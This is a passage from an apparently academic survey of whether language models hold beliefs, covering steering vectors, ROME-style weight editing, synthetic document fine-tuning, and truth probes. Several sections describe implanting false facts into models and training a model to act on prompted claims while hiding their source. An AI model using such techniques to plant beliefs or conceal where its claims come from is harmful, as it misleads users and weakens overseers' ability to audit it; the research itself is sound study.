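Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a record and a summary an evidence weight of 58 to 66, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 and a summary only 39 to 49. Current models can therefore be well calibrated, but it isn't clear from their replies whether this depends on hidden calculation.

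#### What steering vectors lack

Li and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between coin-toss records with 75 and 25 per cent heads, and added it once to the last few positions of a record of sixteen tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the continuation about as much as a real difference between records would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the change remained in the first model and 24 per cent in the second, whereas 42 and 43 per cent of the effect remained when the records really differed. A passage of the same length about a town library left the change in place, so the new tosses removed it, rather than the extra text.

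They propose that these models keep no running count and instead recompute the belief for each answer from the text that attention can reach. On this account, that text contains no tosses that would support a steered answer. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 recorded tosses from everything after the record, including the new tosses and the question. The evidence weight fell from 14 to 4, even though the activations for the other 16 recorded tosses had been computed with attention to the hidden ones. This supports the explanation but doesn't identify the mechanism.

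The result was different in Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid model in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet. After a steering vector was applied at sixteen positions, 40 per cent of its effect remained after sixteen new tosses, compared with 29 per cent for a real record. The fast weights may have stored the altered activations and carried them forward. Li and colleagues steered only one hybrid model, so they couldn't separate the effect of its architecture from other differences between models.

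Even in the hybrid, evidence weight could not be set directly by editing activations. Adding the difference between the activations for 64-toss and 8-toss records to those for the 8-toss record left that record worth 2 to 3 observations instead of 21. Transplants didn't raise its weight either.

Bigelow and colleagues' vectors behave differently because they act on the model the whole time it processes the prompt, so they continue to have an effect as new text is added. A constant shift in log-odds is the right form for a prior that favours one of two hypotheses, but not for a prior about a coin's rate of heads, whose influence should shrink as tosses accumulate.

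### Hebbian, Bayesian or neither?

A Hebbian memory strengthens an association each time it recurs, and for a record of coin tosses this can be identical to weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Let the coin be a key of length 1, with the values (1, 0) for heads and (0, 1) for tails. If the memory starts by returning (1, 1) and each toss adds the outer product of its value and the key, then after k heads in n tosses the memory returns (k + 1, n − k + 1). The share for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the Bayesian answer, with an evidence weight of n.

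Adding decay to this Hebbian memory gives the discounted counts that Gupta and colleagues fitted to their models. The decaying corrections in Piotrowski and colleagues' transformer are also additive. Decay in a Hebbian memory could therefore explain why a record of 64 tosses counts as only 20 to 53.

The delta rule, by contrast, moves the answer a fixed fraction of the way towards each new toss. It stores a rate but not the number of tosses behind it, so a long record carries no more weight than a moderately long one. Qwen3-8B's continuation looks like this, with an evidence weight of 3 to 7 for records of any length from 8 to 64, even though the model has only standard attention. In Qwen3.8-27B, which does use the delta rule in most layers, the evidence weight grew with the length of the record, to about a third of the number of tosses. So we evidently can't infer how a whole model behaves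 from the update rule in some of its layers.

Summaries separate the Hebbian prediction from the Bayesian one more clearly. A summary is a single statement, so a memory that only counts repetitions would give it the same evidence weight whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. An ideal Bayesian observer would give the 64-toss summary eight times as much weight. In the smaller models, the weight changed by a factor of 0.7 to 3.5, which is closer to the Hebbian prediction of no change, but a single summary counted as much as dozens of tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the weight grew fifteenfold, more than the eightfold increase of the Bayesian prediction.

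Neither account predicts that the same tosses should have less effect at the end of a line, or that the wording of a question should change how firmly a model holds its answer. Bigelow and colleagues' curves don't quite match either account. With independent examples, Bayesian evidence and Hebbian strength should both grow by equal steps, but in their formula each example adds less than the one before. The open-weight models' answers were consistently close to Bayesian only after written reasoning, in which the models reached them by explicit arithmetic.

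A more direct test would be to show a model a record of 64 tosses twice and tell it that the second is a copy. If its memory strengthens with repetition, the model would update as if it had seen 128 tosses, whereas an ideal observer would update on only 64.

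## What happens when a belief is changed by altering the weights?

Changing the connection weights can alter a stored belief, which a prompt or a steering vector cannot do. Researchers mainly do this either by calculating a small change to particular connections, which is called model editing, or by training the model further on text written as if the new belief were true. They usually test both methods with false statements, because a model that asserts one afterwards is unlikely to have learned it elsewhere.

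### Where to make the change

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), a widely used editing method, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early language model, recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 factual sentences to complete, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in. Adding noise to the vectors for the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

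They then restored the original activations in one place at a time and left the rest noisy. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. They tested this idea with ROME, which writes a new fact into one of those layers.

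### A write that protects other answers

ROME treats the MLP's second matrix of connection weights as a Kohonen memory. The key k is the pattern of hidden activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over different preceding texts. To find the value v, ROME uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output that would make the model give the new answer. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower when its city changes. ROME then changes the connection weights by

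ΔW = (v − W·k)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀ·C⁻¹k)

where C = Σ k·kᵀ, summed over the stored keys. The first bracket is the error from the delta rule. The delta rule writes along the key itself, but ROME writes along C⁻¹k, which turns away from directions that other keys use heavily. Of all the changes that produce the new value exactly, this one causes the smallest total squared change in what the other stored keys retrieve.

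The rule updates the answer for Ana, who moved to Rome, without changing the answer for her brother in Madrid. Their keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k1 is (1, −0.75). The dot product of this direction with the brother's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so changing the weights along it can't affect his answer.

| After this step | Ana | Brother |
|---|---|---|
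| Both facts learned | (1, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 1, 0) |
| Delta-rule write of Rome | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.64, 0.6) |
| ROME write of Rome | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 1, 0) |

The connection from the second input unit to Rome is now −0.75, the value reached after many alternating delta-rule writes. Those writes needed the brother's correct answer each time, whereas ROME needs only his key. ROME therefore preserves whatever his key retrieved before the edit, including the 0.6 of cross-talk from Lisbon.

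This protection is complete only while some direction is orthogonal to all the other keys. With two input units, no such direction exists once there is a third person, say the siblings' mother, with the key (0, 1). The best direction for changing Ana's answer is then about (1, −0.29), which shifts the brother's reading by 37 per cent of Ana's error and the mother's by 29 per cent in the opposite direction. The delta rule would have shifted the brother's reading by 60 per cent and left the mother's unchanged, because her key is orthogonal to Ana's. ROME reduces the total squared damage from 0.36 to 0.22, but some of that damage now affects the mother's reading.

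Language models are in the same position. Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden units, while the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME covers over 20,000 subjects. The researchers can't list every key the model uses, so they estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Keys that rarely occur in such text are the least protected from an edit.

### What one edit changes

Their test set, CounterFact, contains false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). After each edit, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases. They also asked about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other physicists, and the model passed if it still preferred that answer.

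| GPT-2 XL after | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning a language model on one fact damaged its answers about related subjects, much as training a small network on penguins alone damaged its answers about other birds. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the answers about related subjects, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the question was reworded. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) did well both at preserving related answers and at handling reworded questions.

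A successful edit doesn't prove that the model kept the old fact in the edited layer, because an edit can override a fact that comes from somewhere else. Any linear map can also serve as an associative memory, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba (2024)* applies ROME to several parts of a language model that isn't a transformer. ROME worked best in the middle layers and at the end of the subject's name, the same place the noise experiment had identified, which is better evidence of where the model kept the fact. But ROME works by changing what the MLP adds to the subject's vector, so its success is also compatible with Ravfogel and colleagues' proposal that this vector contains the facts.

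After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than the sentence used to make it, but the model guessed the rest of Curie's career. As with the reversal curse, edits work in only one direction. Editing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark, which requires a second edit.

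### What edits leave undone

Someone who learns that Ana has moved to Rome will also conclude that she now lives in Italy. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tested whether editing a language model's weights also changes related beliefs in this way. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences in which some properties of a person, place or thing made others more likely. For example, a person who had studied at a certain school of architecture was likely to be an architect. A Bayesian model of the same sentences gave the exact probabilities that should follow from each edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, because edits generalised poorly to related beliefs.

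Outside such an artificial world, it is often unclear what an edited model ought to believe. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from some third country. AGM revision allows any of these conclusions as long as the resulting beliefs are consistent. A Bayesian standard gives a more definite answer, but that answer depends on the model's other beliefs, so two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had taken this into account.

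An editing method also lacks information that a rational person would use. Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and why, but an editing method receives only a sentence and its new ending. An edit may also change only one of the ways a model expresses confidence. A model can express 80 per cent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and editing the probability may leave the written statement unchanged.

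Hase and colleagues also doubt that editing uses any belief-revision process in the model. Ordinary training uses a fixed collection of text, so it never requires a model to work out what else must change when a fact does. There is little reason to expect a few training steps on one sentence to start such a process. A model may not even have a single set of beliefs to revise, since it learns to imitate many authors who disagree. When an edit fails to change related beliefs, the fault may lie with the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or the assumption that it has a single set of beliefs.

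Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) introduced the belief graph in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* to map how a model's beliefs depend on one another, which would help to show where an edit has failed. They also trained editing methods to make changes that generalise, stay local and can be made one after another. These methods greatly improved the consistency of the models' beliefs, but the experiments suggested that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

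*Language Models with Rationality (2023)* uses the same term for a graph of statements joined by logical rules. Each statement starts with the truth value the model gives it and a confidence level, and a separate reasoning procedure changes the truth values to fit the rules better. The method resembles Thagard's ECHO and revises the answers drawn from the model without changing its connection weights.

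Even the successes of editing may be misleading, because most tests replace a true answer with a false one. According to the 2024 paper, inserting falsehoods into models has proved easier than correcting their mistakes, which is what people usually want from an edit.

### Many edits at once

The small side effects of individual edits can add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated answer in a random direction by 1 per cent of the error the edit corrects. A thousand edits would typically shift that answer by about 32 per cent of one such error, because the total of random shifts grows with the square root of their number.

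Garcia and colleagues measured the damage in a one-layer transformer that had learned which authors wrote which books. Their score combined the same three tests as CounterFact's. When they changed a tenth of the facts, earlier editing methods scored from about 30 to 55 per cent. The best was AlphaEdit, a stricter method related to ROME that changes weights only in directions where the protected keys have almost no component.

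They did much better by replacing the whole MLP with a new one trained on the revised list of facts. This method, MLP swapping, scored 99.9 per cent and hardly affected the model's predictions of other words. In a second experiment, they used an MLP they had built as a Hebbian memory. Swapping then scored above 98 per cent and the best earlier method scored 84.7 per cent, so the damage depends partly on how the MLP arranges its facts.

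Like interleaved learning, MLP swapping succeeds because the new MLP learns the old facts along with the changed ones. This requires a complete list of what the model should know, which nobody has for a large language model. The result shows that a network designed for the purpose can keep its facts separate from its other abilities, but not that the facts are separate from one another.

### Training on documents that assume the fact

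Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether a model can adopt a new fact as thoroughly as the facts it learned in its original training. They used 24 false facts and, in their main experiments, gave them one at a time to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended. Others contradicted recent news, technical knowledge or basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, and they tried three ways of getting the model to accept it:

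- Prompting used the most effective of 20 sets of instructions that another language model had written.
- Editing used AlphaEdit to insert each claim in the description.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. An equal number of ordinary web pages made the model less likely to bring up the fact everywhere.

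They then measured how deeply the model believed the fact. One example is the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and SDF both did well, except with the least plausible facts.

AlphaEdit did poorly. It often established one part of the story without the rest, and making many more edits didn't reliably help. One difficulty is finding a suitable key, because the activations at the end of a subject's name also contain information about the earlier part of the sentence. If the claim is complicated, the edit may attach the new value to the earlier wording as well as to the subject.

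Slocum and colleagues tested the robustness of these beliefs by telling the models that their training had included something false, asking them to find errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models usually defended it. More reasoning made little difference. In one case, a smaller model trained by SDF recalled that the common advice was 350°F and still chose the false figure of 450°F.

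The exceptions were mostly facts that contradicted basic knowledge. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text. By the functional standard, this model only partly believed the law.

One test of internal representation used a probe trained to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. After either prompting or SDF, the probe classified most of the false facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter test, on a smaller model, trained probes on the inserted facts themselves to find any direction in the activations that distinguished the false ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the SDF facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

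A model may still believe an inserted fact that a probe detects. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to traces of that style.

### A false fact in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. Each training document followed a prompt that stated the fact the document assumed. They then put new facts in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source.

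On simple questions, this "belief rate" rose from 9 per cent for the original Qwen3-8B to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on the particular fact with SDF, except when the fact concerned recent events. When a user twice insisted that it was wrong, it kept to the false claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with under 1 per cent for the original model and a higher rate for models trained on the particular fact. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on about 90 per cent of the new facts, but it managed this without citing the prompt no more than 20 per cent of the time.

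Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. The belief rate rose further, but it measures nearly the same behavior that the training rewarded, so the model may only have learned to hide the fact's source.

They therefore examined the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they favour. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "wrong" and "false" appeared in the lens for the original model but almost disappeared for the trained model, even before reinforcement learning. This suggests that the trained model wasn't just pretending, but the evidence is weak, because training also made those words much rarer for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the lens also didn't indicate which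 facts the model would defend when challenged.

SDF stores the particular fact in the connection weights. With this method, the weights store a general tendency to accept whatever appears in a certain place, and the fact is present only in the activations. In one respect, this supplies what Hase and colleagues found missing, because the model has learned a way to take on new beliefs. But the model accepts a claim whether or not there is evidence for it, so the method falls well short of rational belief revision.

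### Does the evidence support separate storage?

ROME gives some support to propositional modularity, because it can change a model's answers about one subject, across various wordings, with little effect on its answers about similar subjects. But methods like ROME often fail to change other beliefs that depend on the edited one.

SDF changes more of those dependent beliefs, but it also affects unrelated ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names were real or fictional. On average, the original model gave invented names, such as a mineral called "orrenite", a less than 1 per cent probability of being real. The average rose to 34 per cent across 25 models, each trained with SDF on one false fact. Their confidence in real things didn't fall. These models had been trained on thousands of documents that confidently described something untrue, so the change may be a side effect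 of that training and not of the belief itself. The average was lower, at 12 per cent, for a single model trained with many facts in its prompts.

None of these methods has yet changed one belief and its consequences without also disturbing unrelated beliefs. This suggests that ROME changes something smaller than a belief, though it doesn't refute modularity, because the tools may be too crude. An association between a subject and an answer can be fairly separate from other associations, but using a fact to plan, estimate and argue seems to depend on many of them.

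The size of the change doesn't explain the difference between the methods. Slocum and colleagues also ran SDF while allowing only a rank-one change to each matrix it trained, the same form as a ROME write. One pass through the documents worked badly, but ten passes produced strong belief. A single outer product in each of these matrices can therefore support a belief that the model applies widely. It matters more that SDF had to find changes that worked across thousands of different documents, whereas an edit has to produce one answer.

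The documents also mention many consequences of the fact, so SDF may teach some of these directly. Direct teaching can't easily explain the more distant effects, though. For example, training a model on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

### Is it learning by repetition?

Some results with SDF look like Hebbian learning, which depends on repetition regardless of the source. Models typically came to believe the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though more documents helped with the least plausible facts. For plausible facts, training repeatedly on a small set of documents worked about as well as training once on a larger set.

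The model accepted the claims to about the same degree whether Slocum and colleagues attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief on some tests, but it often made the documents vaguer too. A careful reader who knew that one program had written all 40,000 documents would have treated them as little more than a single source.

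The content of the documents mattered more. Revising them to state the fact more directly and match the description more closely greatly increased belief, while making them more realistic increased it much less. A memory that only adds associations would also benefit from consistency, since conflicting documents attach different answers to the same cue.

The effect of variety is harder to explain by repetition alone. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. When all the documents were paraphrases of one description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it was much worse at using the claim in other tasks than a model trained on varied documents. Varied documents give the network more cues for the same claim, which an associative memory could use. But the network also used the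 claim in tasks unlike any of the documents, so it must have generalised from the cues it had seen.

Sutradhar and Roger found that repetition also helped only a little in their method. With 40 training facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the belief rate only from 28 to 32 per cent. Adding more facts helped much more, because the model had to learn that the facts shared the same place in the prompt.

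The result about credibility also doesn't show that models ignore the quality of their sources, because a model could ignore a source's reputation and still learn from its record. Slocum and colleagues changed the names attached to the claims but gave the model no chance to learn which names had been right before. Hase and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes learned more from data that had been useful for predicting later data.

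## Do language models have internal states that pass tests for belief?

Researchers can make a model act as if a false statement were true, but this doesn't show whether its ordinary answers come from beliefs. To find out, some look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false and influences what the model writes. A linear probe that separates true sentences from false ones defines a "truth direction", the direction in activation space from the patterns for false sentences towards those for true ones.

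### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling such a state belief-like. Each is a matter of degree, and a state can meet any one of them without being a belief:

| Criterion | What it requires | A property that passes but isn't belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The values read from the model are mostly right about things it should know | "True and contains no negation", if no test sentence has a negation |
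| Coherence | The values obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | "True in a possible world where penguins fly" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject | "Contains the word *not*" |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its text | "The subject of the sentence is plural" |

Accuracy is one of the tests because true beliefs would help explain why language models do so well. The test applies only to settled questions, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. But on settled questions, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to check online or accepted by scientists.

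Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But researchers would have no general way to read those beliefs, and couldn't use what they learned about cities to find out what the model believes about medicine.

The plural example passes the use criterion only on a loose reading, since Herrmann and Levinstein require the model to use the state in a way appropriate to belief. In their example, a model has to recommend the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. This is a stronger test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a state that only controlled the model's use of the word "true"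 would pass that easier test.

A probe can be accurate without detecting what a model believes, because it is trained to give correct answers whether or not the model uses the same information. Suppose an investor's predictions about shares are always wrong, and his niece makes excellent forecasts by reversing them. Her forecasts come entirely from what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them.

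### Probes that failed on negated sentences

Problems with early probes led to the criteria. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, and the results were fairly impressive. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the method on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. Its probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

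They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. These are the results at layer 56:

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

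For the last column, the training set included both the original versions of the tested statements and negated statements about the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a property that coincides with truth in simple sentences but not in other sentences.

However, a probe can fail in this way even if the model represents truth perfectly. Suppose one unit's activation is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. For affirmative sentences, a second unit's activation is +1.5 if the sentence is true and −1.5 if it is false. For negated sentences, these signs are reversed. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might add the first activation to 1.5 times the second. It would then score a true affirmative sentence at 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 and a true negated one at 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so it would get every negated sentence wrong. With enough negated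 sentences in its training, the probe would learn to ignore the second unit.

Some evidence supports an arrangement like this. According to Vicidomini (2026), Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that affirmative and negated sentences share a representation of truth that occupies several dimensions. Levinstein and Herrmann trained their second set of probes for facts on sentences of which only about 3 per cent were negated, which may have been too few. They also examined only layers 52, 56 and 60, so they could have missed a clearer signal earlier in the model. Their result is good evidence against those probes, but weaker evidence that LLaMA had no representation of truth.

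#### Looking for coherence instead

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without telling the probe which sentences were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them the values p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two values add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80 per cent. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA with simple sentences, accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, little better than guessing.

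The probes had learned to detect negation, which also satisfies the formula. At layer 56, they gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. Values of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the formula to 0.0001 whichever sentence is true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide the difference between affirmative and negated sentences, but the adjustment didn't work here.

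Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence could never be enough, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. One of their examples, "true in some other possible world", meets the requirement that the values for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and a single example is enough for their argument. Another, "true and commonly believed", doesn't clearly meet it. A little-known truth lacks that property because few people believe it, and its negation lacks it because it is false, so both values would be 0 unless the probe treated negated sentences by a different rule. Thagard's ECHO had a similar problem with coherent false stories.

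### Evidence from later models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The results for accuracy and use were good. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose outputs should match how often they are right, and by testing probes on datasets they were not trained on. When they trained the probes on diverse data, the truth directions were consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were especially encouraging.

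A probe can succeed on many subjects even if the model has no single state for truth. Suppose one unit records whether statements about cities are true and another does the same for plants. A probe that adds the two activations would work for both subjects. Testing the probe on a subject left out of its training is therefore more informative than adding that subject to the training set. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

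Vicidomini also found that the difference between true and false lies mostly along one axis for known facts, but spreads across more dimensions as a model's knowledge decreases. If this holds generally, a single truth direction will be least reliable for questions on which the model has little knowledge. These may include many of the questions whose answers researchers can't check themselves, where a belief probe would be most useful.

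*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context generally increases the separation between true and false statements. Context that conflicts with what a model learned in training changes the geometry more than context that agrees with it. Larger models distinguish relevant from irrelevant context mainly by changing the truth vector's direction, while smaller models do so mainly by changing its length. These effects make sense if the probe detects active beliefs. Adding "Ana has moved to Rome" to a prompt should change how a model represents "Ana lives in Lisbon", even though its connection weights stay the same.

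There is also evidence that models use these directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, steering along the truth vectors reversed the model's true-or-false label in nearly every case for three of the four model families tested. In the fourth, Qwen, the label switched every time only on the dataset where the context contradicted the model's stored knowledge. However, a direction could control the label without affecting any other use of the information. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing belief in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, which examines pairs of sentences where one bears on the other. They found that truth directions help carry the inference from a premise to a hypothesis. On the functional account, combining with other information in this way is part of a belief's role.

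*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more sceptical reading. It argues that probes and steering vectors don't target concepts, and it relates probe scores to the model's representations for particular answers. On this view, a direction that researchers take to represent truth might reflect which answer the model is about to give. The two readings are hard to separate when the only task is labelling sentences as true or false, because an accurate model will usually be about to answer "true" when the sentence is true. They predict different results for the record-player question, because neither of its answers is the word "true".

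### Why a text predictor might track truth

Some critics think language models couldn't have beliefs even in principle. Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model only models which words are likely to follow which others, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor may care only about money, but her beliefs about companies help her make a profit. Tracking truth could help a model predict words in the same way.

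For example, suppose a collection of texts contains pairs of statements that are either both true or both false, with equal numbers of each kind. A model that ignores the first statement can give the true ending of the second a probability of only one half. A model that recognises whether the first is true can raise that probability almost to 1 when it is true and lower it almost to 0 when it is false. Real texts are less regular, but a writer who claims that the moon landing was faked is more likely than most to make other false claims too.

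The model would benefit from using one signal for every subject, since a false statement about the moon can help predict a false statement about vaccines. Ordinary next-token training can therefore favour a truth direction even if nobody labels sentences as true or false. But the favoured signal might differ from truth. If writers usually repeat a popular mistake alongside accurate statements, "what reliable-sounding writers say" would predict the text better than truth would. A probe for that property could pass tests of accuracy, coherence and uniformity on settled questions, and the model would use the property.

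### Must a belief aim at the truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think that a representation may be accurate and useful without being a belief. Their argument concerns standards of correctness. If someone falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant, the belief is defective just because it is false, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining the same thing just because it is false.

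Pre-training, in which a model learns only to predict text, aims to match the patterns in its data. An internal state does its job if it improves the predictions, whether or not it represents the world correctly. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model doesn't generally have beliefs, even if it contains an accurate model of the world. They think that its states can become beliefs in three ways:

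- engineers train the model further with human feedback that rewards truthful answers
- engineers connect the model to the world through a camera or other sensors
- designers choose the training text because it is true

They acknowledge problems with these routes. For example, human raters reward answers they believe to be true, and those beliefs can be wrong.

On the last route, oddly, two identical networks might differ in whether they have beliefs. If two developers trained identical models on the same texts, one choosing the texts because they are true and the other for their style, the resulting networks could have the same connection weights and activations and respond to every prompt in the same way, yet only one might have beliefs. Philosophers who explain a state's function by its history may accept this, but it fits less well with the functional account used so far. On that account,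 either both networks have beliefs or neither does, because their states have the same causes and effects.

The same distinction determines whether a model ought to be coherent. Human beliefs should be consistent because they aim to represent a world without contradictions. A pre-trained model learns from texts that contradict one another, so requiring consistency would go against its task. Hofweber and colleagues would call such a model arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Once training gives a model the aim of truthfulness, it ought to be consistent, and contradictory beliefs make it irrational. So the moderate coherence that Mendozza and Søgaard found might count as a failure in a model trained to be truthful but not in one that is only pre-trained. For Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, we have less reason to attribute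 beliefs to a model at all if it falls far short of coherence.

### How strongly does a model believe something?

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence, or degree of belief, attaches to a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of every reply that agrees, such as "yes", "yeah" or "sure", to get as(p), and those of every reply that disagrees to get ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

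cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing excludes replies that do neither, such as a statement that the model can't discuss the subject. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.72 to replies that agree that Paris is in France, 0.08 to replies that disagree and 0.20 to all others. Its credence is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. A coherent model would then have a credence of 0.1 that Paris is not in France. If its credence in that is 0.25, the two add up to 1.15, which violates the rules of probability.

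This definition works for any proposition and needs no probe. Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am certain that p" from it because a well-functioning model should give them only when its credence is high, and we can't check whether it does if those replies helped determine the credence.

They accept that what counts as agreement might depend on the question, but they doubt that this matters much. Negative questions seem to be a real difficulty, because someone who answers "No, it isn't" to "Is it the case that Paris is not in France?" could be rejecting the negative statement or agreeing with it. Coherence tests depend on such questions, so the ambiguity could make a consistent model look inconsistent.

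The formula also measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and it would give the wrong result for a model that lies. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a stronger belief is harder to give up when new evidence arrives, but two equal credences can have very different weights of evidence behind them.

### Internal evidence and behaviour

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to explain an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, such as its beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. People explain one another in these terms, and he expects them to be central to understanding AI too. The main challenge he identifies is "thought logging", or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. For a model reading about Ana, the log might record a belief that she lives in Lisbon, then a question about whether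 she has moved, then a belief that she lives in Rome.

A truth direction would provide only part of such a log. An experimenter can use it to check a sentence they have chosen, but it doesn't reveal which propositions the model is considering. It also can't distinguish a belief from a goal. A model that plans to make "the door is open" true and a model that believes the door is already open may represent the same content in different ways, and a log would need to show whether that content is a goal or a belief.

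Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, describe a common way to distinguish beliefs from desires and intentions in a model, which they call the "Common-Sense Methodology". Researchers decide what each kind of state typically does, then look inside the model for a state that has the functions of belief but not those of desire or intention. Friedman and Duede argue that in typical cases "ecological worries" undermine the use of interpretability tools for this purpose, so evidence from inside a model needs support from its behaviour.

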